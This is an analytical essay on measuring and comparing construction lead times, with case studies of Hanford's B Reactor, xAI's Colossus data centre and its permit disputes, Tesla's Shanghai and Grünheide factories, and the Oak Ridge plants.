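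Dealing with the waste has taken far longer. Gerber includes photographs from March 1944 of crews building underground tanks for highly radioactive waste from the separation plants. The tanks only stored the waste, and Franklin notes in *B Reactor* that Hanford is still an active site under Superfund, the government's programme for cleaning up contaminated land. Wartime haste cannot explain all the contamination, however. B Reactor ran until 1968, at up to eight times its original power, and the government added more reactors during the Cold War. Much of the waste came from decisions that later managers had more time to consider. The lead time shouldn't include cleanup, since the plant was producing without it, but a cost comparison between fast and slower projects should.

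### Choosing comparable dates

It is best to start with the facility's purpose. Hanford's was to produce plutonium, so the facility includes the reactor, its water supply and at least one separation plant. The count should cover the whole lead time of that facility, which was about 26 months for B Reactor and its supporting works. Full power at one reactor is still a slightly generous finish date, because the first delivery of plutonium was only a sample.

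Decision dates are often private or unclear. The earliest known signed contract, land purchase or order for major equipment can stand in for one. If two dates are equally plausible, giving both results is better than picking one. Counting from Roosevelt's approval in June 1942, for example, would make Hanford's lead time 32 months instead of 26.

When comparing two projects, using equivalent start and finish dates matters more than using ideal ones. Tesla's eight months in Shanghai ran from groundbreaking to trial production. The nearest equivalent at Hanford is the 13 months from the start of the water plant to criticality. Comparing Tesla's eight months with Hanford's 26 would make Tesla look more than three times as fast, mostly because the dates don't match. Even the 13-month figure is a poor basis for comparing the builders, since one was building a car factory and the other the first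 large nuclear reactor.

A claimed construction record is suspect if the announcement gives only the number of months, without naming the first and last events. It is more suspect if the count starts at a late physical step, such as marking out the main building, when crews had already been working on roads, housing or water. A count that ends before the plant has made anything is also suspect, because the serious faults in a new design often appear only when it runs. B Reactor's 11-month count both starts late and ends early in these ways, although the Department of Energy does at least give the dates.

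Comparing different figures for the same project also helps. If one account gives 11 months and another 13, the counts probably start from different events, and identifying those events will usually show what the shorter figure omits. The Department of Energy had no obvious need to exaggerate, since B Reactor was a great achievement by any count. A company trying to attract customers or investors has more reason to choose the shortest figure.

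## Counting what was already there: xAI's Colossus in Memphis

xAI's claim that it built Colossus in 122 days has problems beyond its dates. When the count began, Memphis already had an empty factory with a power connection and a gas supply nearby. xAI put its computers in the factory and rented much of the equipment it would otherwise have had to wait for. An estimate of how long a similar data centre would take on open ground has to add the time needed to put up a building, supply it with power and gas, and wait for equipment.

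A data centre for training AI is mostly a hall full of specialised chips. Colossus began with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, wired together to work on one model. The chips use a great deal of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so the hall needs industrial-scale power and cooling. The building can be plain, and xAI was able to use an old factory because its standard racks had liquid cooling built in.

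### From May 2024 to 200,000 chips

Elon Musk, xAI's founder, announced on 2 September 2024 that the team had brought all 100,000 chips online that weekend, 122 days after work started (Hetzner, *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, 2024). Counting back from 31 August gives a start date of 1 May, which is consistent with the May groundbreaking reported on xAI's web page, *Our gigafactory of compute*.

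xAI had chosen the site earlier. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal group that opposes the company's use of gas turbines, reports in *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* that local officials had negotiated with xAI for months before the public announcement on 5 June. *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an anonymous compilation of documents from the dispute, dates xAI's choice of the factory to March. Hetzner dates it to June, but work started in May, so June is probably the date of the announcement.

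Musk said the system went live early on 22 July, according to Data Center Dynamics. Lockwood notes that Nvidia has said training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, so the first rack probably arrived around 3 July. About half of the 122 days had passed by then, presumably spent preparing the building, the power and the cooling.

| Date | Day | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | – | xAI chooses the factory | Anonymous compilation |
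| 1 May | 0 | Work starts | Calculated from xAI's claim |
| 5 June | 35 | Public announcement | Public event |
| 12 June | 42 | 16 gas turbines on site | Satellite images, cited by opponents |
| About 3 July | 63 | First rack arrives | Calculated from Nvidia's claim |
| 22 July | 82 | First training run | Musk's claim |
| 31 August | 122 | 100,000 chips online | Musk's claim |
| 7 November | 190 | Regional power supplier approves 150 MW | Public decision |
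| 1 February 2025 | 276 | 200,000 chips | Calculated from xAI's claim |

xAI also says that it doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. The two periods add up to 214 days, but the company's own timeline gives 276 days from groundbreaking to the doubled size in February 2025. The simplest explanation is that the 92-day count began around 1 November, two months after the 122-day count ended. Both figures could then be accurate, but they leave out the gap between them, and 200,000 chips took nine months rather than seven.

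The doubling seems real. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI data centres, put the total at roughly 200,000 H100s and similar chips, plus about 30,000 newer ones, in *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025). That estimate dates from September 2025, so the February date still depends on xAI's own claim.

### How much was running on day 122

The best check on the claim of 100,000 chips is the electricity supply. Patel, quoted by Tom's Hardware, estimates that running them all takes about 155 megawatts (MW). Colossus's permanent supply grew in stages and didn't reach that size until 2025.

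xAI started with the factory's old grid connection. Buntz (2025), in *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI ‘Colossus’*, puts its capacity at 15 MW, but xAI was drawing only 8 MW in July 2024. The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), planned to raise the capacity of the substation next door to 50 MW, which it said needed only several more circuit breakers. MLGW's chief executive told the city council that the work would cost $760,000 and be ready by 1 August, WREG reported.

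Gas turbines on trailers supplied most of the rest. Tom's Hardware put their capacity at 35 MW in July, which is 14 units of 2.5 MW each. *xAI Colossus Memphis* also finds 14 small turbines in satellite evidence, probably the same machines, but identifies them as a 5.2 MW model. At that rating, the 14 turbines and two larger units on site had a total capacity of about 106 MW by 12 June.

So xAI had between 43 MW and 156 MW on day 122, depending on the size of the turbines and whether the substation upgrade was finished. At Patel's rate, that is enough power for between 28,000 chips and all 100,000. If the upgrade was on time but the turbines were the smaller model, there was enough for about 55,000. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 32,000 chips were online in July and expected the rest by the fourth quarter, so there is reason to doubt that all of them were running by the end of August.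 More than half were probably running by then, and possibly all.

The chips were on site before they were running. The Daily Memphian's *XAI supercomputer to turn on mid-August* cited an unnamed source saying that all 100,000 had arrived but that workers still had to install them in racks. After installation, engineers had to fix mismatched firmware and tangled network cables, according to Buntz. Kennedy toured the finished halls for *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* and repeated the 122-day figure. But Supermicro, which supplied many of the servers, sponsored the tour, and Musk's team reviewed the footage before its release, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. The tour is therefore good evidence that the cluster existed but only weak evidence for the 122-day figure.

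The permanent power supply came later. Any customer wanting more than 100 MW needs approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal corporation that sells Memphis its power. SELC opposed xAI's request for 150 MW. In a letter to TVA's board on 1 August, Sink (2024), general counsel of Memphis's utility, replied that neither the utility's board nor the city council had to approve the request first. TVA's board approved it in November, when Colossus was already online and running on temporary turbines, as West Kentucky Star's *TVA board meets in Murray* reported.

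xAI built a new substation to deliver this power, which was in use by mid-2025. MLGW later listed 142 MW from the new substation and 8 MW from the old one. The site also has 150 MW of Tesla's Megapack batteries, according to Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee*. Batteries add no energy of their own, but they can cover short outages and smooth the sharp swings in demand that occur when thousands of chips start and stop together. In return for its grid supply, xAI accepted terms that let the utility cut its power when the grid is under strain.

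### Turbines without air permits

xAI ran the Memphis turbines for about a year without an air permit, the approval that limits what a source of pollution may emit. When SELC asked the Shelby County Health Department for the site's turbine permits in August 2024, the department had none. By April 2025 there were 35 turbines, with a capacity of about 420 MW. SELC says its thermal images showed more than 30 of them running, after the mayor had said that only 15 were.

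The department said temporary turbines didn't need a permit. They could run for 364 days under an exemption, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. In July 2025 the department explained in writing that temporary turbines of any size were "nonroad engines", a legal category meant for movable machinery. SELC and its client, the civil rights organisation NAACP, replied that under federal law this category excludes any engine covered by the pollution standards for new stationary sources. Those standards apply even to turbines mounted on vehicles for transport, and every turbine at the site was well above the minimum size.

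xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit covering 15 permanent turbines, and the department granted it on 2 July. The NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed two weeks later. xAI called the appeal baseless and said that it had always complied with the law, that the 15 turbines would make the site the lowest-emitting of its type in the country, and that it had already shut down all the temporary ones, according to WREG. The appeal claimed that some of those were still on site.

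The county's Air Pollution Control Board dismissed the appeal on 15 December 2025 by six votes to one, Tri-State Defender reported. The board found the appeal moot, with no dispute left to settle, because xAI said the temporary turbines were gone. At the hearing, xAI cited data showing no high pollution levels near the site, according to Action News 5's *Shelby Co. Air Pollution Control Board denies appeal over xAI’s turbine use* (2025). The permit stands, and the board never ruled on whether the earlier turbines had been legal. A month later, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its turbine standards and said that even portable or temporary turbines need permits. This contradicted the county's reasoning but didn't reopen the case.

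By then xAI had done much the same thing across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second data centre, Colossus 2. The state's Department of Environmental Quality told the company in July 2025 that turbines on trailers were mobile and temporary and needed no permit. xAI had installed 27 by December and has since increased the number to 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The NAACP sued in April 2026 and later asked the court to stop the turbines while the case continues. Earthjustice, which also represents the NAACP, estimates on its case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, that the first 27 could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year.

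In June the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case on xAI's side and to dismiss the suit, calling the data centre a matter of national security. In July, six months after the EPA stated that such turbines need permits, the department said the agency's administrator backed the request, as Kanu and Wittenberg reported in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (2026). The department argued that the EPA may choose which cases to pursue and had decided against this one, according to Greenberg Traurig, a law firm.

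On 19 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown let the federal government join the case but refused to dismiss it. On 30 October she refused xAI's own request to dismiss and held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* notes that she had not yet ruled on the request to stop the turbines. She had also not decided whether xAI was liable. Mississippi's regulator replied that it was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. At the end of November the federal government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

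The NAACP's lawyers link the speed of the Southaven plant directly to the missing permits. In Memphis, the time saved depends on how long a permit would have taken. The county took nearly six months to approve 15 turbines. If xAI had applied on 1 May 2024 and waited that long, it could not have run its turbines until late October, three months after the first training run. But Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines in 55 days in early 2026, and at that pace xAI would have had a permit before the chips arrived. SELC called the three weeks between the public hearing and that approval absurdly short, and has challenged the permit. Going without permits therefore saved Colossus between nothing and three months, or more if a proper review of all 35 turbines would have taken longer than the county's review of 15.

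### Adding back the inherited assets

xAI fitted out an existing building to make Colossus, though even specialists such as Ontiveros and colleagues describe it as "erected from scratch in 122 days". A fair comparison with a greenfield project has to include the time needed to create what xAI inherited.

Those times overlap, so only a delay to the critical path counts. Suppose a record build took time T. For each inherited asset, let D be the time needed to create or obtain it from nothing, and s the time between the start of work and the day the builder first needed it. If the builder could begin on every asset on the first day, the greenfield time is

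T + max(0, D₁ − s₁, D₂ − s₂, …).

An asset that would have been ready before anyone needed it adds no delay. Among the others, only the longest delay matters. The formula assumes that a late asset delays the finish by as long as it is late, and that no asset has to wait for another. If a gas line can't be laid until a road is built, for example, their times have to be added together first.

The next table applies this to Colossus. The times for the new substation and the permanent power plant come from xAI's projects. The other times are assumptions about how long a fast, well-funded builder would take.

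| Asset | Time to create or obtain (D) | First needed (s) | Delay (D − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and prepared ground | 5–8 months | 0 | 5–8 months |
| Gas line from a nearby main | 6–10 months | 2.7 months | 3–7 months |
| New 150 MW substation | about 12 months | 2.7 months | about 9 months |
| Chips, if ordered at the start | about 6 months | 2 months | about 4 months |
| Permanent gas plant instead of rented turbines | about 24 months | 2.7 months | about 21 months |
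| Permanent cooling instead of rented units | about 6 months | 2.7 months | about 3 months |

The factory probably saved more time than anything else that came with the site. On an open field, workers would have had to grade the land, lay foundations, and build a frame, roof and floor before installing any racks.

Access to gas mattered almost as much, because the turbines needed it. The factory is in an industrial district close to TVA's Allen plant, a 1.1-gigawatt gas-fired power station, so large pipelines were already nearby. On a site far from any gas main, laying the gas line could easily take longer than constructing the building.

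The old 15 MW electricity connection saved little time by itself, because it supplied only a tenth of what the chips needed and turbines could have replaced it. The substation next door was more useful, since a cheap upgrade could more than triple the connection's capacity within weeks.

xAI didn't have to wait for a chip factory, because Nvidia was already making H100s in quantity. It also had a head start from using chips that Nvidia had delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company, according to Hetzner. A greenfield builder might not miss this advantage. If the building takes five to eight months, chips ordered on the first day would probably arrive before it was ready.

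Rented equipment is different because it does not belong to the site. A builder on open ground could also rent turbines and cooling units, so the time saved by renting should be added back only if the question is about a builder who can't. Rental supplies are limited, and xAI reportedly rented a quarter of the country's mobile cooling capacity. Buying turbines is much slower than renting them. xAI acquired its Southaven power plant site in July 2025 and plans to replace the temporary turbines there with a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant by July 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*. That is two years, even though xAI is in an unusual hurry. The permanent turbines are already late, and Mississippi has let xAI keep some temporary ones for an extra five months.

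For a greenfield site near a gas main, with rented turbines and cooling, the longest delay is constructing the building. That adds 5 to 8 months to Colossus's 4, for a total of 9 to 12 months. This agrees with 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*, which reports that a skilled builder can finish a new data centre in under a year, though new power generation for it could take a decade. A builder who had to rely on a new substation would need about 13 months if it arrived as quickly as xAI's did, and one who had to wait for a permanent gas plant would need about 25. The delays in the table add up to more than four years, mostly because the same months are counted several times.

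xAI says it was told that the project would take 24 months, and Buntz reports quotes of 18 to 24 months for new construction. Set against 122 days, the quotes make xAI look about five times as fast as an ordinary builder. But they were for a new building, and xAI used an old one. On equal terms, the comparison is 9 to 12 months against 18 to 24, so xAI was about twice as fast. That is still impressive, though the quotes come only from the company and may have covered a different power supply.

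The full lead time is longer. It was about 7 to 9 months if xAI chose the factory in mid-March and had all 100,000 chips running in the fourth quarter, as SemiAnalysis expected. Without an existing factory, it would have been roughly 12 to 17 months.

### How many similar sites there might be

Nobody needs the greenfield figure if there are plenty of empty factories with power. xAI found more than one, and its cluster now occupies three reused industrial buildings around Memphis and Southaven, totaling 2.6 million square feet, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, by measuredai. The company also bought the site of a former power plant for its Southaven turbines.

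Three buildings in one area within about two years suggest that large empty shells are not especially rare. About 55 American metropolitan areas have more than a million people, as Memphis does. If each had one to three suitable buildings, there would be roughly 50 to 150 in the country. This is a guess from a single case, and it is probably high, since xAI chose Memphis because the area had what it needed. A few dozen is a safer figure for planning.

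Far fewer empty buildings would come with enough power. The Electrolux factory's supply could run only about 10,000 chips, and even Memphis soon reached the limits of its grid. Fortune (2025) reported that when xAI announced plans for a million chips, the head of the utility warned that the expansion might not be possible. The compilation's estimate for those chips is 1,000 to 1,500 MW, about a hundred times the factory's original connection. At that size, using an empty building saves a few months of construction, but the builder still has to create nearly all of the power supply.

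## Permits and government help: Tesla's Shanghai factory

Tesla's Shanghai car factory is the usual example of how much a helpful government can speed up construction. Officials in Lin-gang, the industrial zone where it stands, still promote the zone with the phrase "Tesla speed". But Tesla also had a tested production line to copy and could import the parts it could not yet make. The factory Tesla built soon afterwards under German law, at Grünheide near Berlin, is the best check on how much the permits mattered.

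### From the agreement to volume output

Tesla signed its agreement with the Shanghai government in July 2018 and obtained 864,885 square metres of land in October, according to Xinhua's *Tesla Shanghai project going smoothly* (2019). The land cost 973 million yuan, or $140 million, as Zhang (2018) reported in *Tesla will produce Model 3 and Model Y in Shanghai*. In early December the city government said that contractors had nearly finished levelling the site. At the official groundbreaking on 7 January 2019, the site was still flat mud with a few piledrivers, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla China Gigafactory Video Update*. January is therefore a fair start date for the buildings, but it leaves out the six months after the agreement and the earlier talks with the city about a factory, which Tesla had confirmed in June 2017.

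| Date | Months from groundbreaking | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | −6 | Agreement with the city |
| October 2018 | −3 | Land and environmental assessment |
| 7 January 2019 | 0 | Groundbreaking |
| 19 August 2019 | 7 | First buildings pass inspection |
| About September 2019 | 8 | First bare car body |
| Late October 2019 | 9.5 | Four complete trial cars |
| 30 December 2019 | 12 | First deliveries, to employees |
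| 7 January 2020 | 12 | First deliveries to the public |
| During 2020 | 12–24 | More than 5,000 cars a week |

Denain and Rivière's eight months to trial production seem to end with the first body shell, a car body without paint, seats or a motor. Wenhui Daily (2019), a Shanghai newspaper, also reports eight months from the start of construction to the first body shell. Ding (2019) reports that Elon Musk told investors in late October that the plant had built four vehicles.

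Tesla itself gives two later dates for the start of production. Its *Q4 and FY2019 Update* (2020) puts it less than ten months after groundbreaking, so by early November at the latest, while its *Annual Report* (2019) puts it in December. The earlier date probably refers to trial cars and the later one to cars for sale.

At the end of December the factory was making more than 1,000 cars a week, its manufacturing director told Fortune (2019). Running at its installed capacity of 150,000 cars a year would have meant making about 3,000 a week. The city had announced a first phase of 250,000 a year, or about 5,000 a week. Output passed that level during 2020, according to Tesla's *Q4 and FY2020 Update* (2021). The full lead time, from the agreement to the intended rate, was therefore between 18 and 29 months.

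### What the government did

Foreign carmakers used to need a Chinese partner or had to pay a 25% import tax, according to PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020). China dropped the partner requirement for electric cars in 2018, before construction began, and Tesla's factory became the country's first wholly foreign-owned car plant. Finding a partner and negotiating a joint venture could easily have taken a year, but that would have been before groundbreaking, so the rule change can't explain the eight months.

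The city also had land ready. The company that runs the industrial park had planned it about ten years earlier, and Tesla got its plot three months after signing, according to Wenhui Daily. In return, the lease requires Tesla to meet targets for investment and, from the end of 2023, for tax payments. A builder who had to buy farmland from many owners and get it rezoned would probably have needed several more months before breaking ground.

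Officials did not waive the environmental review. Chinese law forbids construction before an environmental assessment, according to *行政审批机关的告知*, a Chongming District government notice to applicants. The city's environment bureau published Tesla's assessment on 24 October 2018, eleven weeks before groundbreaking.

The government helped more by approving the factory in stages. An official document cited by Monika (2019) in *Tesla Gigafactory 3 in Shanghai said to complete four major workshops* split the first phase so that the stamping, body, paint and assembly workshops would be ready in September 2019, and those for seats, powertrains and motors in March 2020. On 11 July, the zone's government set up a special group so that inspections would finish at the same time as construction, according to Global Times' *Tesla's Gigafactory in Shanghai receives first comprehensive acceptance certificate*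 (2019). Tesla received the first certificate on 19 August, within three days of applying, and a second on 16 September, as Ruffo (2019) reported in *Gigafactory 3 Receives Another Comprehensive Acceptance Certificate*.

Officials approved the factory in stages, which saved about three months. If they had inspected the whole first phase at once, Tesla could not have sold cars before March 2020. Tesla still needed a place on the national list of approved carmakers, and *Tesla Gets Manufacturing Approval In China* (Kane, 2019) reports that it got one in mid-October.

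Several of the reforms that Shanghai advertises came too late to have helped Tesla's factory much. The city's trial rules for granting environmental approval in exchange for a signed undertaking appear in the July 2019 issue of its gazette, Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *上海市人民政府公报* (2019). The plan to cut the steps for a construction licence from 19 to 14 also dates from 2019, according to Doing Business Shanghai's *Shanghai upgrades reform measures to optimize business environment* (2019). Lin-gang's claim that it can issue four key certificates in five days is about the zone's ordinary service, not Tesla's project. According to Guanhai (2025), Lin-gang officials did save time on Tesla's later battery factory by adding two bridges to an existing waterworks project instead of changing the city plan, since a change could have taken a year.

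State-run utilities connected the factory quickly. Wenhui Daily reports that the final water connection took four days. Electricity probably mattered more, since a car plant needs a large supply. A new substation for xAI in Memphis took about a year. Tesla needed full power about eight months after groundbreaking, so a similar wait would have delayed it by up to four months.

Chinese state-owned banks lent Tesla much of the money for the factory, but only one loan, of 3.5 billion yuan in March 2019, came early enough to help with construction. The largest loan, 9 billion yuan for the plant, and a credit line of 2.25 billion yuan for working capital came in December 2019, when the factory was already running. Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) shows that the company's cash fell to $2.2 billion in March, little more than the roughly $2 billion budgeted for the factory's first stage. Tesla raised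 more from investors in the following quarter, so it could probably have paid for the work without the banks' loans, but it might have had to slow down in the spring.

The savings after groundbreaking overlap, because a factory can wait for electricity and for an inspector at the same time. If approval in stages saved three months and the power connection saved up to four, government help shortened the time from groundbreaking to first sales by perhaps three to five months, from 15–17 months to 12. The help may have saved more time than that before groundbreaking.

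### What Tesla brought itself

In Shanghai, Tesla was building a simplified copy of a production line it already ran. Its first Model 3 line, at Fremont in California, took about a year to go from the first deliveries to 5,000 cars a week, and Tesla credits the speed in Shanghai to lessons from that launch. It put final assembly in one area in Shanghai instead of the two it used at Fremont.

According to Tesla, the Shanghai line cost about 65% less per unit of capacity than the American one. Cheaper Chinese labour and materials explain some of this. But Tesla also expected its next line at Fremont, which used lessons from Shanghai, to cost about 50% less. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from the design, although the new Fremont line also benefited from being built at an existing factory.

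A better design helped less with the ramp-up. Shanghai took up to a year from the start of production to reach 5,000 cars a week, which may be no faster than Fremont. The comparison is a little unfair to Shanghai, because the pandemic briefly closed the plant in early 2020.

The main contractor was Shanghai Construction Group, one of China's largest builders, with plenty of experience in big industrial projects. It is also owned by the city, so its help was partly political. But Tesla would have had many experienced contractors to choose from in Shanghai even without special favour from the government.

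Some suppliers were close by or moved closer. Saint-Gobain, which makes windscreens and glass roofs, began trial production at a new Shanghai plant in October 2019, according to Pandaily's *Tesla Shanghai Factory Ready for Production*. The Korean company LG Chem had started mass-producing battery cells for the cars.

Even so, only about 30% of the parts in the first cars came from within China, the manufacturing director said at the end of 2019. Tesla began making battery packs in Shanghai only late that year, and the motor workshop was not due until the following March, so early cars must have used motors, and probably packs, from elsewhere. By December 2025 the local share had reached 95%, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*. A company making a product that nobody else makes yet could not start with imported parts, so it would need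 its whole supply chain in place before selling anything.

### The same company in Germany

Tesla announced the Grünheide factory in November 2019 and expected the first deliveries in 2021. It applied for its main environmental permit that December, began foundation work around June 2020 and delivered the first cars on 22 March 2022.

| Period | Shanghai | Grünheide |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement or announcement to start of building | 6 months | about 6.5 months |
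| Start of building to first public deliveries | 12 months | about 21.5 months |
| Total | 18 months | 28 months |

Tesla began building in Germany about as soon after the announcement as it had in Shanghai, so permits did not make it start later. The whole ten-month difference between the two projects arose after building began. Tesla started this soon even though it first had to clear a pine forest and a court stopped the felling for several days. This was possible partly because the state of Brandenburg had zoned the land for industry about 20 years earlier, when it hoped to attract a BMW factory.

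German authorities can let construction begin before the final permit if approval looks likely and the builder promises to restore the site if the permit is refused. Tesla built nearly all of its German factory under a series of these provisional permits. It received the final permit on 4 March 2022 and delivered cars 18 days later, so by the end it was clearly waiting for permission.

The length of the wait for the final permit is less clear. At an open day in October 2021, Musk said he hoped to make the first cars in November or December. If that was realistic, the final permit delayed Tesla by three or four months. The provisional permits and court cases may have added another month or two by interrupting work. Permits would then account for about half of the ten-month difference.

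Tesla caused some of the permit delay itself by adding a battery cell factory to the plans in 2021, which meant the authorities had to consult the public again. The remaining months were probably due to the pandemic, a more complicated paint shop, new methods for casting the car body, and a construction industry less used to working at Shanghai's pace. A comparison of two factories can't show precisely how much each cause contributed.

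Still, German permitting would have delayed a faster builder more. Tesla waited about 26 months between its German application and the final permit. If it had faced the same wait in Shanghai from October 2018, it could not have sold a car before December 2020, almost a year after it did.

### Removing approval time and overlapping it with construction

A government can make approvals shorter, or it can let the builder start while they continue. Suppose that a full approval takes A months, construction takes B months, and the builder can start after a provisional approval of a months. If construction has to wait for the full approval, the project takes A + B months. If the two can overlap, it takes

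max(A, a + B).

At Grünheide, full approval took about 26 months from the application, but provisional permits let Tesla start building after about 5. If the factory was ready in December 2021, construction took about 18 months. Waiting for full approval before building would have taken about 44 months in total, while building during the approval process took 26. The provisional permits therefore saved Tesla about 18 months, far more than the three or four it later lost waiting for the final permit.

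Building during the permit review saves time but carries a risk. Had Brandenburg refused the final permit, Tesla would have had to tear down a factory that cost billions of euros. A large company with political support can take that risk, but a small firm's bank may not allow it. The public also bears a risk, because officials will find it hard to refuse a permit for a factory that is already standing. Shortening the review instead avoids putting a finished building at risk, but it gives officials and neighbours less time to find a problem.

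Germany did both in 2022 when it built a terminal at Wilhelmshaven, on the North Sea, to import liquefied natural gas. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and Germany needed to replace Russian gas before winter. Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced plans for the terminal on 27 February. Crews drove the first pile on 5 May, finished the new jetty 194 days later and opened the terminal on 17 December, less than ten months after the announcement.

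The LNG Acceleration Act took effect on 1 June, almost four weeks after workers drove the first pile. It exempted urgently needed floating terminals from environmental impact assessment, gave the public one week to inspect the plans and one more to object, and sent lawsuits directly to the Federal Administrative Court. The assessment alone would almost certainly have delayed the opening until after that winter.

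But the terminal was mostly a ship, the *Höegh Esperanza*, which stores liquefied gas and turns it back into vapour, and which had been in service since 2018. A new ship of this type takes two years or more to build, so without an existing one Wilhelmshaven would have opened at least a year later, even under the same law. The port also had an older jetty to extend, and the energy company Uniper had already planned and then dropped a similar terminal there. The main new works were the jetty and a 26-kilometre pipeline to the gas network.

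The Act also covers a terminal on land at Stade, near Hamburg, which does not use a ship. Its investors committed the money in March 2024 and planned to open it in 2027, a building time of about three years. The changed law made ten months possible at Wilhelmshaven only because the ship, the slowest part to build, already existed.

### The case for review

The main reason to review a factory before it opens is that some damage is hard to undo. Part of Tesla's Grünheide site lies in a drinking-water protection area, and residents worried that the plant would pollute the groundwater or use too much of it. On the day Tesla got its final permit, a court in Frankfurt an der Oder ruled that the state had approved extra pumping by the local water company without properly consulting the public.

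A quickly built factory's suppliers can also pollute. The Chinese environmental group IPE searched public records and reported in *Tesla Polluting under a low carbon halo* that a number of Tesla's suspected suppliers had received penalties since 2018, for offences that included discharging badly polluted wastewater. The findings do not concern the Shanghai plant, and weak enforcement elsewhere in China is no evidence that Tesla's own review was careless. But a fast approval for one factory is little evidence of how much harm the larger supply chain that grows around it will cause.

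A safety inspection can be both quick and thorough. Lin-gang's special group had already been working on the project for five weeks when Tesla applied for the certificate, so three days did not necessarily mean a cursory inspection. Inspectors who follow a project from the start may find more faults than those who see it only when it is finished, but they may also feel more pressure to approve it, especially when the city has promised an opening date.

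Review also gives local people some say. In February 2024, nearly two-thirds of the Grünheide residents who voted opposed Tesla's plan to clear more forest for an expansion. The vote wasn't binding, but Tesla reduced the area it wanted to clear, and the council approved the smaller plan that May. Shanghai held no such vote, and the city was the project's landlord and promoter as well as its regulator.

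Delay also has drawbacks. At a capacity of 150,000 cars a year, each month of delay means 12,500 fewer electric cars, many of which would have replaced petrol ones. At Wilhelmshaven, environmental groups objected to the chlorine-treated seawater that the ship would release, but Germany risked running short of gas. A shorter review is reasonable in an emergency, but it is less reasonable to treat the resulting building time as normal, since few countries would want to approve every factory that way.

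The best way to speed up permits is to shorten the wait without reducing the scrutiny. Inspecting finished workshops while crews complete the others has very little downside for the public, as does hiring more officials to clear a queue. Cutting the time for objections or dropping the environmental assessment removes protection, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the review would have found.

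### American attempts to speed up data centres

The US government has tried both approaches for data centres. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on projects that add more than 100 MW of electricity demand or cost at least $500 million. The order directed agencies to exempt more of these projects from detailed environmental review, put them on an existing fast track for federal permits, and offer federal land. Two months earlier the Supreme Court had told judges to defer more to agencies on what an environmental review must cover, which makes approvals harder to overturn.

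In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency issued guidance that builders could start on parts of a plant that emit nothing, such as office foundations, before they had an air permit. It planned to add this to its regulations in 2026. That December the House of Representatives passed a broader bill, the SPEED Act, which would limit the scope of federal reviews and give opponents 150 days to sue.

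These measures will probably save less time than their supporters hope. The main federal review law applies only when a federal agency builds, funds or approves something. An exemption from that review greatly helps projects on federal land, but many data centres stand on private land and need mostly state and local permits. The air permit for xAI's turbines in Memphis, for example, came from the county.

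Connecting to the grid often takes longer than getting a building permit. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates transmission between states, to write standard rules for connecting users larger than 20 MW. He suggested 60-day studies for data centres that agree to let the grid operator cut their power when supplies are short. For a site near a strong transmission line with spare capacity, the shorter study could save a year or more. Elsewhere the builder would get permission sooner but still wait for the same transformers and power lines.

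## Priority over other users: the Oak Ridge plants

During the Second World War, the American government could shorten a builder's wait for equipment such as transformers by telling factories which customers to serve first. No customer had higher priority than the Manhattan Project, whose plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, went up quickly partly because other war programmes waited. A builder without such priority should expect to take longer, because permission to build does not speed up equipment deliveries.

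### The four plants

Oak Ridge's main job was to enrich uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind the bomb needed, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in weight. Three of the plants did this in different ways, and the fourth made plutonium:

- Y-12 sent electrically charged uranium through a magnetic field inside vacuum tanks. The lighter atoms curved more sharply and landed in a separate collector.
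- K-25 pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers in 2,892 successive stages. The lighter molecules passed through slightly more often.
- S-50 held a liquid uranium compound between a hot pipe and a cold one. The lighter molecules tended to gather near the hot pipe and rise.
- X-10 was an air-cooled reactor that made small amounts of plutonium and served as a partial pilot for B Reactor at Hanford.

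| Plant | Construction began | First operation | Useful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 | February 1943 | Autumn 1943, with repeated failures | Early 1944 |
| X-10 | February 1943 | November 1943 | Experimental plutonium, early 1944 |
| K-25 | May 1943 (power plant), September 1943 (process buildings) | April 1944, tests without usable barriers | From February 1945, in stages |
| S-50 | July 1944 | September 1944, first section | All sections running by March 1945 |

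Y-12 cost $303 million to build, and almost $573 million including research and operation to the end of 1946, according to the Department of Energy's *Y-12 Electromagnetic Separation Plant*. Its construction workforce peaked at almost 12,000 in July 1944, and its operating workforce at almost 22,000 a year later. K-25 cost $500 million and employed 12,000 people, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*.

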